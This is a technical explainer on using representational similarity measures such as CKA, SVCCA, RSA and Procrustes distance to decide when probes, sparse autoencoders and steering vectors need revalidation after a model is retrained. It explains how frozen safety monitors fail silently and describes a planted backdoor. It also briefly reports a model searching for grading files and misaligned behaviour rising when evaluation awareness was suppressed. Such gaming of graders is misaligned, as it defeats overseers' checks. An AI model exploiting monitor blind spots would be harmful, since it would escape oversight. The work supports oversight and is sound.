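# Using representational similarity measures to decide when interpretability tools need recalibrating after retraining

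## The decision to be made after a model is retrained

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers build tools that search these intermediate computations for particular signs, such as signs that a request is harmful or that the model is treating a conversation as a test. Some developers now use these tools as safety checks. But researchers fit each tool to one version of a model, and developers keep changing their models. They fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller, chosen set of texts), compress them to make them cheaper to run, and replace them with new releases. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the old tool can stay in use or needs a full recheck.

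Fully rechecking an interpretability tool after a model is retrained takes a lot of work, while comparing the model's internal representations before and after retraining takes very little. If the representations have barely changed, a team may be tempted to leave the tool as it is.

### What the tools work on

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation vector between them holds 1,152 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space of 1,152 dimensions. Prompts that share a property, such as being harmful, often have activations in roughly the same region, and the interpretability tools rely on this.

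A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the activations of labelled examples. A linear probe's score, s = w · h + b, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector h, plus a constant b. The learned weights w define a direction in the activation space, and the score rises as a point moves along it. In a guardrail, the probe flags any prompt whose score reaches a threshold T. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies such guardrails, with T set so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. It also cites work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes probes that other researchers have trained to detect whether a statement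 is true, whether a response is deceptive, or whether a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the basic form given in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), an encoder computes c = ReLU(Mh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Mᵀc. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁, which penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and active dictionary entries. Each entry is called a latent and is zero on most inputs. The dictionaries Chopra used for Gemma 3 1B have between 16,384 and about 262,000 latents. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

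Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a safety check built on such latents. Staff trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model and picked out latents for concepts like deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by illegitimate means). They sampled transcripts from the model's later training and flagged those where a latent's peak activation fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An automated pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups. In one case, the model searched the filesystem for files specifying how its task would be graded while a latent named "strategic manipulation" was active.

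Probes and SAEs only observe a model, but steering vectors can test what causes its behaviour. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs and watch whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic used steering on Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress the internal representation of being under evaluation. The worry behind such an experiment is that a model could pass every test by behaving well only when it represents the situation as a test. According to a passage from the company's report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the suppression led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, in particular cooperation with misuse.

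### Why the position of the activations matters

A frozen tool is one that a team fitted on the old model and now applies unchanged to the new one. Suppose retraining moves a prompt's activation from h to h + d. The frozen probe's score then changes by w · d. This change depends only on the component of d along w, so a displacement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, however large it is. The probe doesn't adjust for the change, because w, b and T are stored numbers. Tools often store other information from the old model too. For example, Shire and Kim's probes first subtract the old model's average from each activation number and divide by the old model's spread, and those statistics also stay frozen.

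An SAE has the same dependence for each of its many thousands of latents. Each latent has its own direction and, in the SAEs Chopra used, its own learned cutoff below which its value is zero, so a small movement near the cutoff can turn it on or off. A steering vector is a displacement in the old model's space. If the new model represents the concept along a somewhat different direction, the same vector pushes partly towards something else. An experimenter who then sees no change in behaviour may conclude that the concept has no causal role, when the vector was just poorly aligned with it.

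None of this produces an error message, because the new model's vectors have the same number of dimensions as the old ones. The tool still outputs plausible numbers.

### Ranking and threshold

Two different numbers describe how well a probe works, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The operating point is the probe's false-positive rate and true-positive rate at the threshold in use. Here, these are the shares of benign and harmful prompts, respectively, that the probe flags.

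In an invented example, a probe scores five benign and five harmful prompts and flags any score of 7 or more. On the old model, the harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.96.

| Case | Benign scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
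| New model, all scores up by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| New model, all scores down by 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New model, scores scrambled | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 10 | 0.48 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

When every score moves by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either. But if the threshold stays fixed, the guardrail blocks two in five benign prompts when the scores rise by 3, and lets through four in five harmful prompts when they fall by 3.

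### How a tool fails

The scrambled case has two possible causes. Retraining may have removed the distinction between harmful and benign prompts from that layer, in which case no adjustment will restore the probe and the team needs another layer or another method. Or the distinction may still be there but lie along a different direction, which the old w no longer matches. The team can't tell which happened from the frozen probe's AUROC, but it can find out by fitting a fresh probe on the new model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this in 42 cases. The fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost, so in that sample the signal had mostly moved to a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also describes the risk that the safety distinction survives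 the update but the old probe stops detecting it reliably.

A shift in all the scores is a separate failure that is much easier to repair, since the team can keep the probe and reset T. It's also the easiest failure to overlook. In the worst case that Shire and Kim measured, a guardrail set to flag 1% of benign prompts flagged 15.12% of them after an update, up from 1.01%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. They say a guardrail fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles and fails open when the rate drops to half or less.

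SAEs can also fail in a way the table doesn't cover. A latent may keep firing about as often as before but on different texts, so the name researchers gave it on the old model is now wrong. Counting activations won't reveal this. Chopra ran frozen SAEs on fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and compared old and new activations and latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the most extreme result for the largest dictionary, the similarity was 0.960 for the activations and 0.557 for the latents. Chopra interprets the divergence as a real change in what the model represents, because the SAE's weights never changed. It seems to me equally consistent with the figures that the old dictionary has become a poor description of activations that still carry much the same content.

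The divergence alone is not enough to decide between the two; somebody has to look at which texts now activate each latent. Fewer of an SAE's latents can also activate after the model changes. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), deleting the smallest half of a Gemma model's weights cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5.

A frozen tool is stale when its performance on the new model fails a stated criterion, and the right criterion depends on how the tool is used. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70, provided it stood at 0.75 or better beforehand. By that standard, the guardrail that flags 15% of benign prompts is not stale. That may be the right verdict for a team that reads the highest-scoring transcripts regardless of their absolute scores, but it is the wrong one for a service that blocks prompts automatically.

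### What a full recheck costs

Revalidation is the full recheck of a tool's performance on the new model. For a probe, this means running labelled examples through the model and computing both the AUROC and the operating point. Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate takes many examples. Shire and Kim note that with 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so about ten prompts determine it. A team that kept its labelled prompts can reuse the labels unless they depend on what the model does. If the probe detects deceptive answers, for example, someone has to label the new model's answers.

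SAEs and steering vectors take more work. Researchers have to inspect the texts that activate each latent they rely on, and repeat the causal tests by sampling the model's behaviour with and without the vector.

There are also many checks to run. Duan's experiment covered two models, four monitored properties, twelve kinds of update, six layers and five probes for each combination, and completed 2,520 of the 2,880 possible cases. A company needs far fewer layers and repeats, but it produces many checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). Anthropic ran its interpretability analyses of Mythos Preview on a variety of early versions. It set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before opening the first of them to wide internal use, which would be too short for a recheck that takes a week.

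Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company evaluates several snapshots during training, but may omit high-effort work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Uplift trials are experiments that measure how far a model helps people with a dangerous task. The same reasoning applies to interpretability tools if a quick measurement can show when rechecking them would change nothing.

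### The trigger as a screening test

A trigger is a measurement with a threshold which, when crossed, means that a tool should be revalidated. As in medical screening, every retrained model gets a quick test, and only a positive result leads to the more demanding one. The quick test could be a similarity measure such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' activations on the same inputs.

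There are four possible outcomes. In a correct alarm, the trigger fires and the tool is stale, so the interpretability team rechecks and repairs it and ends up with a working tool. In a false alarm, the team does a recheck that finds nothing wrong, which may delay a release. If false alarms are frequent, people will start to ignore the trigger. In a correct silence, the tool works and nobody rechecks it, so the only work is the measurement. In a miss, the tool is stale but the trigger doesn't fire, so nobody rechecks it.

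A miss, where the tool is stale but the trigger does not fire, mostly harms people outside the team. A stale guardrail may block ordinary users' harmless requests or allow misuse that hurts people. If the tool supplies evidence for a safety assessment, its errors also affect the people who rely on that assessment. This is already a concern because Anthropic cites interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 as an indication that the model is aware, during its occasional reckless actions, that they are transgressive.

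The trigger's sensitivity is the share of stale tools that it flags, and its specificity is the share of working tools that it doesn't flag. Suppose that 20 of 100 frozen tools are stale, and that the trigger has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 10 stale tools and 8 working ones. Of the 82 tools it doesn't flag, 10 are stale, or about one in eight. With a sensitivity of 0.9, only 2 of the 74 unflagged tools would be stale.

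The share of tools that are stale matters as much as the quality of the trigger. If only 2 tools in 100 were stale, a trigger that never fired would be right 98% of the time, even though it would miss every stale tool.

After an alarm, somebody rechecks the tool and learns whether the alarm was justified. Nobody checks when there is no alarm, so a miss can stay hidden until it causes visible harm. The team can learn how often its trigger misses only if it also rechecks the tool in some of the cases that raised no alarm.

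Tools can be revalidated after retraining without first measuring similarity. Duan recommends doing this by default after any fine-tuning, with light spot checks after quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision). Duan does use a statistical predictor of staleness, but only to decide which tools to check first, and describes its role as "triage, not certification". A measure used for triage need not be very reliable, because tools low on the list are still checked later. It must be much more reliable if a reassuring reading is used to skip the check altogether. CKA may not meet that standard because, as Shire and Kim point out, it takes account of neither the probe nor its threshold. The question is therefore whether a reading of "little has changed" justifies continuing to trust the tool.

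## How the similarity measures are computed and what each ignores

Each similarity measure ignores some changes by design, so a finding that little has changed applies only to the kinds of change the measure can detect. The formulas show which changes each measure ignores.

To compare two versions of a model, a team runs a fixed set of reference prompts through both and records the activations at one layer. The old model's activations form a table X with n rows, one for each prompt, and p columns, one for each activation dimension. The new model's activations form a second table, Y, with the prompts in the same order. Most measures begin by centring both tables, which means subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. The formulas below are for centred tables unless otherwise noted.

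An invariance of a measure is a change to the activations that leaves the measure's value the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort several dozen measures by their invariances, and four kinds of change matter here. A translation adds the same vector to every activation. A rotation turns the cloud of points about the origin and keeps all lengths and angles; here the term also includes reflections and swaps of axes. A uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch the cloud along some directions and squeeze it along others, as long as another linear map can undo the change.

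### Matching directions: SVCCA and PWCCA

The measures came out of the problem of comparing separately trained networks. If two networks start from different random weights, nothing makes dimension 7 in one correspond to dimension 7 in the other. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same toy task and plotted the activations of their most active neurons across the data. The two networks' curves looked quite different, but when the researchers searched for weighted sums of neurons instead, they found pairs of curves, one from each network, that were almost identical up to a sign.

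Raghu and colleagues' method has two steps. The first is a singular value decomposition of each centred table, which finds perpendicular directions in the activations and ranks them by how far the prompts spread along each. They keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance and drop the rest, which they regard as mostly noise. The second step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds one weighted sum of the old model's dimensions and one of the new model's whose values across the prompts correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. The next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, gives ρ₂, and so on. SVCCA is the average of these correlations and lies between 0 and 1.

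The computer doesn't have to search for the pairs. Let U_X be the table with one column of n values for each direction kept from X, every column scaled to length 1, and let U_Y be the same for Y. The correlations are the singular values of U_YᵀU_X. If nuc(M) stands for the sum of a matrix's singular values (its nuclear norm), and k is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept, then

SVCCA = nuc(U_YᵀU_X) / k.

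CCA alone ignores any invertible linear map, because a weighted sum of stretched and mixed columns is still a weighted sum of the original columns. SVCCA is slightly less invariant because it drops some directions before applying CCA. A map that stretches one direction and squeezes another can change which directions SVCCA keeps to explain 99% of the variance, so SVCCA ignores the map only if the retained directions span the same space as before.

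A plain average gives each retained direction the same say. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared networks at different points in training with their own final state. Many of the correlations were still moving well after the networks' performance had settled, and Morcos and colleagues took the unsettled directions to be noise that drags the average down. Their variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the average with a weighted one:

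PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here xⱼ is column j of X, and hᵢ is the vector of values that the old model's i-th weighted sum takes across the prompts, scaled to length 1. A direction that accounts for more of the old activations gets a larger weight.

PWCCA takes its weights from X alone, so exchanging X and Y changes the result. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) and Klabunde and colleagues both list PWCCA as not invariant to rotation, because rotating X changes the weights. That entry could mislead a team choosing a recalibration trigger. If X holds the old model's activations, retraining changes only Y, and applying an invertible linear map to Y changes neither the correlations nor the weights. Used this way, PWCCA ignores more than any other measure in this section.

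### Matching relations between prompts: RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) describes each prompt by its distances to the others, so it can compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for neuroscience, where a researcher may want to compare a brain area with a neural network that shares none of its dimensions. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes RSA as a bridge between incompatible spaces because it uses these distances.

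There are three steps. Compute the distance between every pair of prompts under the old model, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers. Do the same under the new model. Then correlate the two lists:

RSA = corr(d_X, d_Y).

Translating or rotating a representation doesn't change the Euclidean distances between its points, and scaling it uniformly multiplies them all by the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation. For the last step, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks of the distances, so any distortion that preserves their order doesn't affect the result either.

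What RSA ignores also depends on the distance it uses. The original RSA compared two activation vectors by their Pearson correlation across dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that this version is sensitive to rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list it as ignoring translation, but strictly that holds only if every dimension shifts by the same amount, because Pearson correlation subtracts each prompt's average across dimensions, not each dimension's average across prompts. Readers therefore can't tell which changes would affect a team's RSA score unless the team names the distance it used.

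Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2019, uses dot products in place of distances. The steps for the linear version are:

1. Centre X and Y.
2. Compute the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives an n-by-n table K = XXᵀ. Compute L = YYᵀ in the same way.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the size of K times the size of L, where the size of a table, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

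CKA is thus the cosine similarity of two tables of prompt-to-prompt similarities. It reaches 1 when the tables are proportional. The same number comes out of p-by-p tables:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

A team can use whichever form gives the smaller tables. Neither needs a singular value decomposition, so running CKA on every checkpoint takes little compute. Linear CKA is the same statistic as the RV coefficient, introduced in 1976. Kornblith and colleagues tried replacing the dot product with a non-linear comparison and found similar results in most of their experiments, so in practice "CKA" nearly always means the linear version. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear CKA depends only on the distances between the prompts, up to a common factor, so it is unaffected by any change to the activations that preserves those relative distances.

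Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure that ignores translation, rotation and uniform scaling but not general linear maps, for two reasons. They proved that a measure that ignores general linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score once the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different starting weights spread their inputs most along similar directions, so the relative scale of directions carries information that CCA ignores.

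One test of these measures used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer in one network, a measure was correct if the layer it scored as most similar in another network was at the same depth. CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. The gap largely closed for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. On ten translation models, CKA scored between 73.6% and 95.6%, depending on where in the layer the activations came from, and PWCCA scored between 87.0% and 96.1%. These results show how well each measure identifies the same layer in two separately trained networks, but not whether a particular probe still works.

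### Matching after rotation: Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance keeps the activations themselves and asks how far apart they remain after the best possible rotation of one set onto the other:

d² = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY).

The best rotation can be computed exactly as Q̂ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A distance of 0 means that a rotation accounts for the whole difference.

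This method is classical, but the early literature on comparing networks gave it little attention. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that the SVCCA and PWCCA papers don't mention it and that the CKA paper covers it only in an appendix.

Two versions of the orthogonal Procrustes distance are in use. Ding and colleagues first centre each set of activations and divide it by its overall size, so their d² lies between 0 and 2 and ignores translation and uniform scaling as well as rotation. Klabunde and colleagues define a version without these two steps, so it is sensitive to translation and scaling. Readers can't tell from the name alone which version produced a number, and the difference is large for a frozen probe with a fixed threshold.

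### Plain activation statistics

A team can also skip the matching and compute statistics for each activation dimension separately. The literature has no standard definitions for these statistics, so the ones here are one reasonable choice. All of them use the activations before centring.

- *Mean shift.* For each dimension, take the new mean minus the old mean and divide by the old standard deviation. A summary might be the largest value across dimensions or the root mean square.
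- *Norm ratio.* Divide the average length of the new activation vectors by the average length of the old ones.
- *Covariance distance.* Let C_X and C_Y be the p-by-p tables of covariances between dimensions. The distance is ‖C_Y − C_X‖ / ‖C_X‖, which is 0 if the dimensions vary, and vary together, exactly as they did before.
- *Raw cosine.* For each prompt, take the cosine similarity between its old and new activation vectors, then average over the prompts. Chopra's figure of 0.960 for a fine-tuned Gemma model is of this kind.

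A team can compute the mean shift, norm ratio and covariance distance from two samples of the same kind of text, even if the prompts differ. If it stored summary statistics for the old model, it doesn't need the old model's individual activations. The raw cosine requires the same prompts for both models. It also requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, while CKA and RSA can compare models of different widths.

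### What each measure ignores

In the table, a measure "ignores" a change if applying that change to the new model's activations never alters the measure's value.

| Measure | Translation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | registers |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores if the retained directions span the same space |
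| PWCCA, weights from the old model | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | ignores | ignores | ignores | registers |
| Procrustes, centred and scaled | ignores | ignores | ignores | registers |
| Procrustes, raw | registers | ignores | registers | registers |
| Mean shift | registers | registers | registers | registers |
| Norm ratio | registers | ignores | registers | registers |
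| Covariance distance | ignores | registers | registers | registers |
| Raw cosine | registers | registers | ignores | registers |

A measure that can detect a kind of change may still miss some cases of it. For example, the mean shift is nonzero after a rotation only if the rotation moves the mean.

### Four points worked by hand

For example, in a layer with two dimensions, the old model might place prompt A at (2, 1), B at (2, −1), C at (−2, 1) and D at (−2, −1). If A and C are harmful, a probe that flags any prompt whose second coordinate is 0 or more separates them perfectly from B and D.

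The averages are already zero, so centring changes nothing. The dot product of A with itself is 5, with B 3, with C −3, and with D −5. The rows for B, C and D contain the same four numbers in a different order. The squares of these numbers add up to 68 in each row and 272 in the whole table.

Suppose retraining swaps the two axes, so that A moves to (1, 2), B to (−1, 2), C to (1, −2) and D to (−1, −2). The dot product of A and B is still −1 + 4 = 3, and the other dot products are also unchanged. The new table therefore equals the old one, and CKA = 272 / (√272 × √272) = 1. For the Procrustes distance, the squared coordinates in each set of points sum to 20 and XᵀY has singular values 16 and 4, so d² = 20 + 20 − 2 × (16 + 4) = 0.

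The frozen probe still reads the second coordinate, which now holds the values that used to be in the first. Its scores are 2 for A and B and −2 for C and D. It flags A and B, so it misses one harmful prompt and blocks one benign one. Its AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The next example keeps the axes fixed and adds (0, 3) to every point, so the second coordinates become 4, 2, 4 and 2. Every score rises by 3, the same failure as in the earlier table of invented scores. The AUROC stays at 1, but the probe now flags all four prompts. Centring removes the shift before CKA is computed, so CKA is again exactly 1. The raw Procrustes distance does reflect the shift: d² = 20 + 56 − 40 = 36, which is 3² for each of the four points.

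A third change multiplies the second coordinate by 4 and leaves the first alone. The probe's scores become 4, −4, 4 and −4, so it still flags A and C. But the relative distances between prompts change considerably, and CKA drops to 512 / 1,088, or 0.47.

| Reading | Axes swapped | (0, 3) added | Second coordinate × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA, PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean with Spearman | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
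| Procrustes d², centred and scaled | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Procrustes d², raw | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Largest mean shift | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Norm ratio | 1 | 1.63 | 2 |
| Covariance distance | 1.03 | 0 | 3.64 |
| Raw cosine | 0 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompts flagged (A and C are harmful) | A, B | all four | A, C |

CKA gives a perfect score in both cases where the guardrail has failed and a poor score in the case where it works. These points were chosen to show this mismatch, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in a real model. They do show that a probe can be useless even when CKA is 1, and that no CKA threshold would detect the failure, because CKA stays at 1 when the probe fails.

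The plain statistics do better here, but all of them have flaws. The mean shift detects the added constant but not the swap. The covariance distance detects the swap but not the added constant, and it is largest for the harmless stretch. Only the raw cosine falls in both failures, but it also falls slightly under the harmless stretch.

The same four points also show how unevenly the measures weight directions. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as

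CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σλ′ⱼ²),

where uᵢ and u′ⱼ are the columns of U_X and U_Y with every direction kept, and λᵢ and λ′ⱼ are the squared singular values of X and Y. Each λ is proportional to the variance along its direction. In the original points, the prompts spread twice as far along the first axis as along the second, so the λs are 16 and 4. If we compare the old points with themselves, plain CCA counts both axes equally. PWCCA gives the first axis twice the weight of the second (taking the matched directions to lie along the axes), the Procrustes formula four times, and CKA sixteen times. So CKA can stay high when retraining destroys a low-variance direction, even if that is the one the probe reads.

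### Inherited coordinates

The invariances help identify networks that have learned similar solutions. Morcos and colleagues compared a group of image classifiers trained on true labels with a group trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. PWCCA showed that the first group had converged on more similar solutions. Cosine and Euclidean distance could not show this, because each network had arrived at its own linear transformation of a similar solution. Kornblith and colleagues give a theoretical reason for ignoring rotation in particular. If the random starting weights favour no direction, training with rotated activations is exactly as likely to follow any given path as training without the rotation. A network's final orientation is therefore due to chance, and a measure sensitive to it would rate two equivalent networks as different.

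A retrained model has no such draw because training starts from its parent's weights. Before the first update, X and Y are therefore identical and the raw cosine is exactly 1. Any difference builds up with later updates. Dimension 7 of the new model continues dimension 7 of the old one, and the later layers that read it have also inherited their weights. The frozen tool depends on this continuity because its w, threshold and stored averages are expressed in the parent's coordinates.

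Klabunde and colleagues say that a measure should ignore exactly those changes under which two representations count as equivalent. They note that treating a rotated version as equivalent makes no sense for word embeddings whose axes already have a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". A frozen probe fixes an axis in the same way. For the probe's purposes, two sets of activations are equivalent only if they give the same scores, and a rotation or translation will usually change the scores.

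None of this requires the coordinates to stay fixed. How far they drift under a given kind of retraining has to be measured, and Tsatsos reports rotation between base and distilled language models. If the coordinates rotate, the frozen tool may fail, so a measure used to trigger recalibration needs to detect the rotation rather than remove it before computing similarity.

Researchers nevertheless applied the invariant measures to retrained models. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), for instance, introduces CKA as a way to compare different networks, whose neurons have no natural correspondence, and also proposes it for comparing one network under two sets of parameters. This is reasonable for testing whether a layer still organises its inputs in the same way. However, a layer can keep that organisation even when a stored direction no longer represents the intended feature.

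The clearest case is a new release that a company trains from scratch with the same architecture. Its layers may well have a high CKA with those of the old model, because Kornblith and colleagues designed the measure to find such matches. But a frozen probe would be reading a more or less random direction, so it would need refitting whatever the CKA.

The invariant measures are more useful alongside the others. If the raw cosine is low while the centred and scaled Procrustes distance is close to 0, most of the change is a rotation, perhaps with a translation or a scaling, and the team may be able to keep the probe and realign its inputs. The Procrustes solution Q̂ makes XQ̂ approximate Y, so multiplying a new activation by the transpose of Q̂ takes it back to roughly where the old model would have put it (after centring, the old averages have to be added back). Klabunde and colleagues describe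 an aligned cosine that applies the rotation first and then averages the cosines. In the example with swapped axes, the raw cosine is 0 and the aligned cosine is 1, and swapping the axes back restores the probe completely.

Measures without the invariances can therefore retain information that CKA discards, but, like CKA, they use no information about the probe. The raw cosine falls even when activations move only at right angles to w, and it can stay very close to 1 when a small movement along w carries many prompts across the threshold.

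## Collecting the activations: prompts, layers and sample size

The formulas start from two tables of activations, X and Y. To fill them, a team has to choose prompts, a format, token positions, a layer and a sample size. Each choice can change the measured similarity even when the models stay the same.

### Which prompts to run

A similarity measure compares two models only on the prompts that a team runs through them. If retraining changes how a model handles a rare kind of input, and the reference prompts contain none of it, every measure will show little change.

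A backdoor is an extreme case, because its creator wants the model to behave normally until a trigger appears. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted one in a small network that recognises digits in street-view photographs. They stamped a small black diamond on the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as 9. The trained network classified 96% of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing.

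They then compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor. Their summary statistic, Δ, is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger Δ means the measure separates the two groups more sharply.

| What the measure compares | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |
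| Weights, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |

The stamped images give the clearest signal, but a team can include them only if it already knows the trigger. The experiment compared outputs, so a measure on hidden activations could give somewhat different figures, but it would still depend on which images the team supplied.

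Tensor similarity needs no images. The network in this experiment multiplies weighted sums together instead of applying a function such as ReLU, so its output is a polynomial in the pixel values, with coefficients determined by its weights. Tensor similarity is a cosine between the two networks' coefficients, weighted so that it measures how well their outputs agree on average over random Gaussian inputs. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's.

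However, the method works only for such polynomial networks, which excludes most leading models. The largest network that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested was a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. A team with an ordinary language model can still compute the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which also requires no prompts, but the result doesn't show which inputs the change affects.

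Most rare inputs are more ordinary than backdoor triggers, but an average can hide changes in their activations too. Suppose a team averages the raw cosine similarity between activations before and after retraining over 1,000 passages of web text, five of which resemble harmful requests. If retraining turned those five activations at right angles to their old directions and left the others unchanged, the average would fall only from 1 to 0.995. A guardrail that uses those activations to detect harmful requests could still have become useless.

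Prompts from the tool's own domain avoid this dilution. For a guardrail, these include both harmful and benign prompts. Some of the benign prompts should sound harmful, since those are the most likely to cross the threshold. For these, Shire and Kim use the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a public test set.

There is also evidence that CKA depends on the data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) computed linear CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the same pair of models could score quite differently from one dataset to the next. Scores varied most for pairs with a middling average and least for pairs with a very high or very low average. A lightly fine-tuned model and its parent should have a high average, so their CKA may vary less, though this is a guess from comparisons between different models.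 Similarity tracked differences in task performance best on datasets drawn from a single domain.

General text is still worth running because an SAE's latents respond to all kinds of text, and a broad sample may catch a change nobody thought to look for. The team should report the results for the two sets of prompts separately, because if they are pooled, the larger set can mask changes in the smaller one. The team should also keep the reference prompts out of the new model's training data. Shire and Kim had to delete 7,598 examples from one fine-tuning set because the same prompts appeared word for word among those reserved for the probes.

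### Holding the format fixed

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps the message in a template that marks whose turn it is and may add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). New releases sometimes change the template, which changes the activations even if the weights stay the same.

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, measured this kind of movement in Gemma 2 2B with its weights frozen. In a control condition, they added padding that lengthened the prompt but didn't help the model classify comments, which was its task. At layer 18, the average raw cosine between activations with and without the padding was 0.961, or 0.845 after centring. Chopra's most extreme fine-tuned Gemma model had a raw cosine of 0.960. The models and layers differ, but extra context can evidently move activations about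 as far as some fine-tuning does.

Changing the context can also make a probe less accurate. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained probes under the original instructions, where they achieved F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) between 0.77 and 0.83. Under instructions or learned prompts optimised for the task, the same probes, kept frozen, scored between 0.16 and 0.73, while fresh probes scored between 0.74 and 0.80. The uninformative padding degraded the frozen probes similarly.

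The prompt format and the weights often change together, as they did in three of the nine updates in Shire and Kim's second set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct added a default system text, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct changed its own, and an OLMo 2 model went from raw text to a chat template. At the frozen threshold, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 2.3 for Llama and 5.9 for OLMo but barely changed for Qwen. None of the six updates that kept the same format doubled the rate, although one cut it to about a twentieth.

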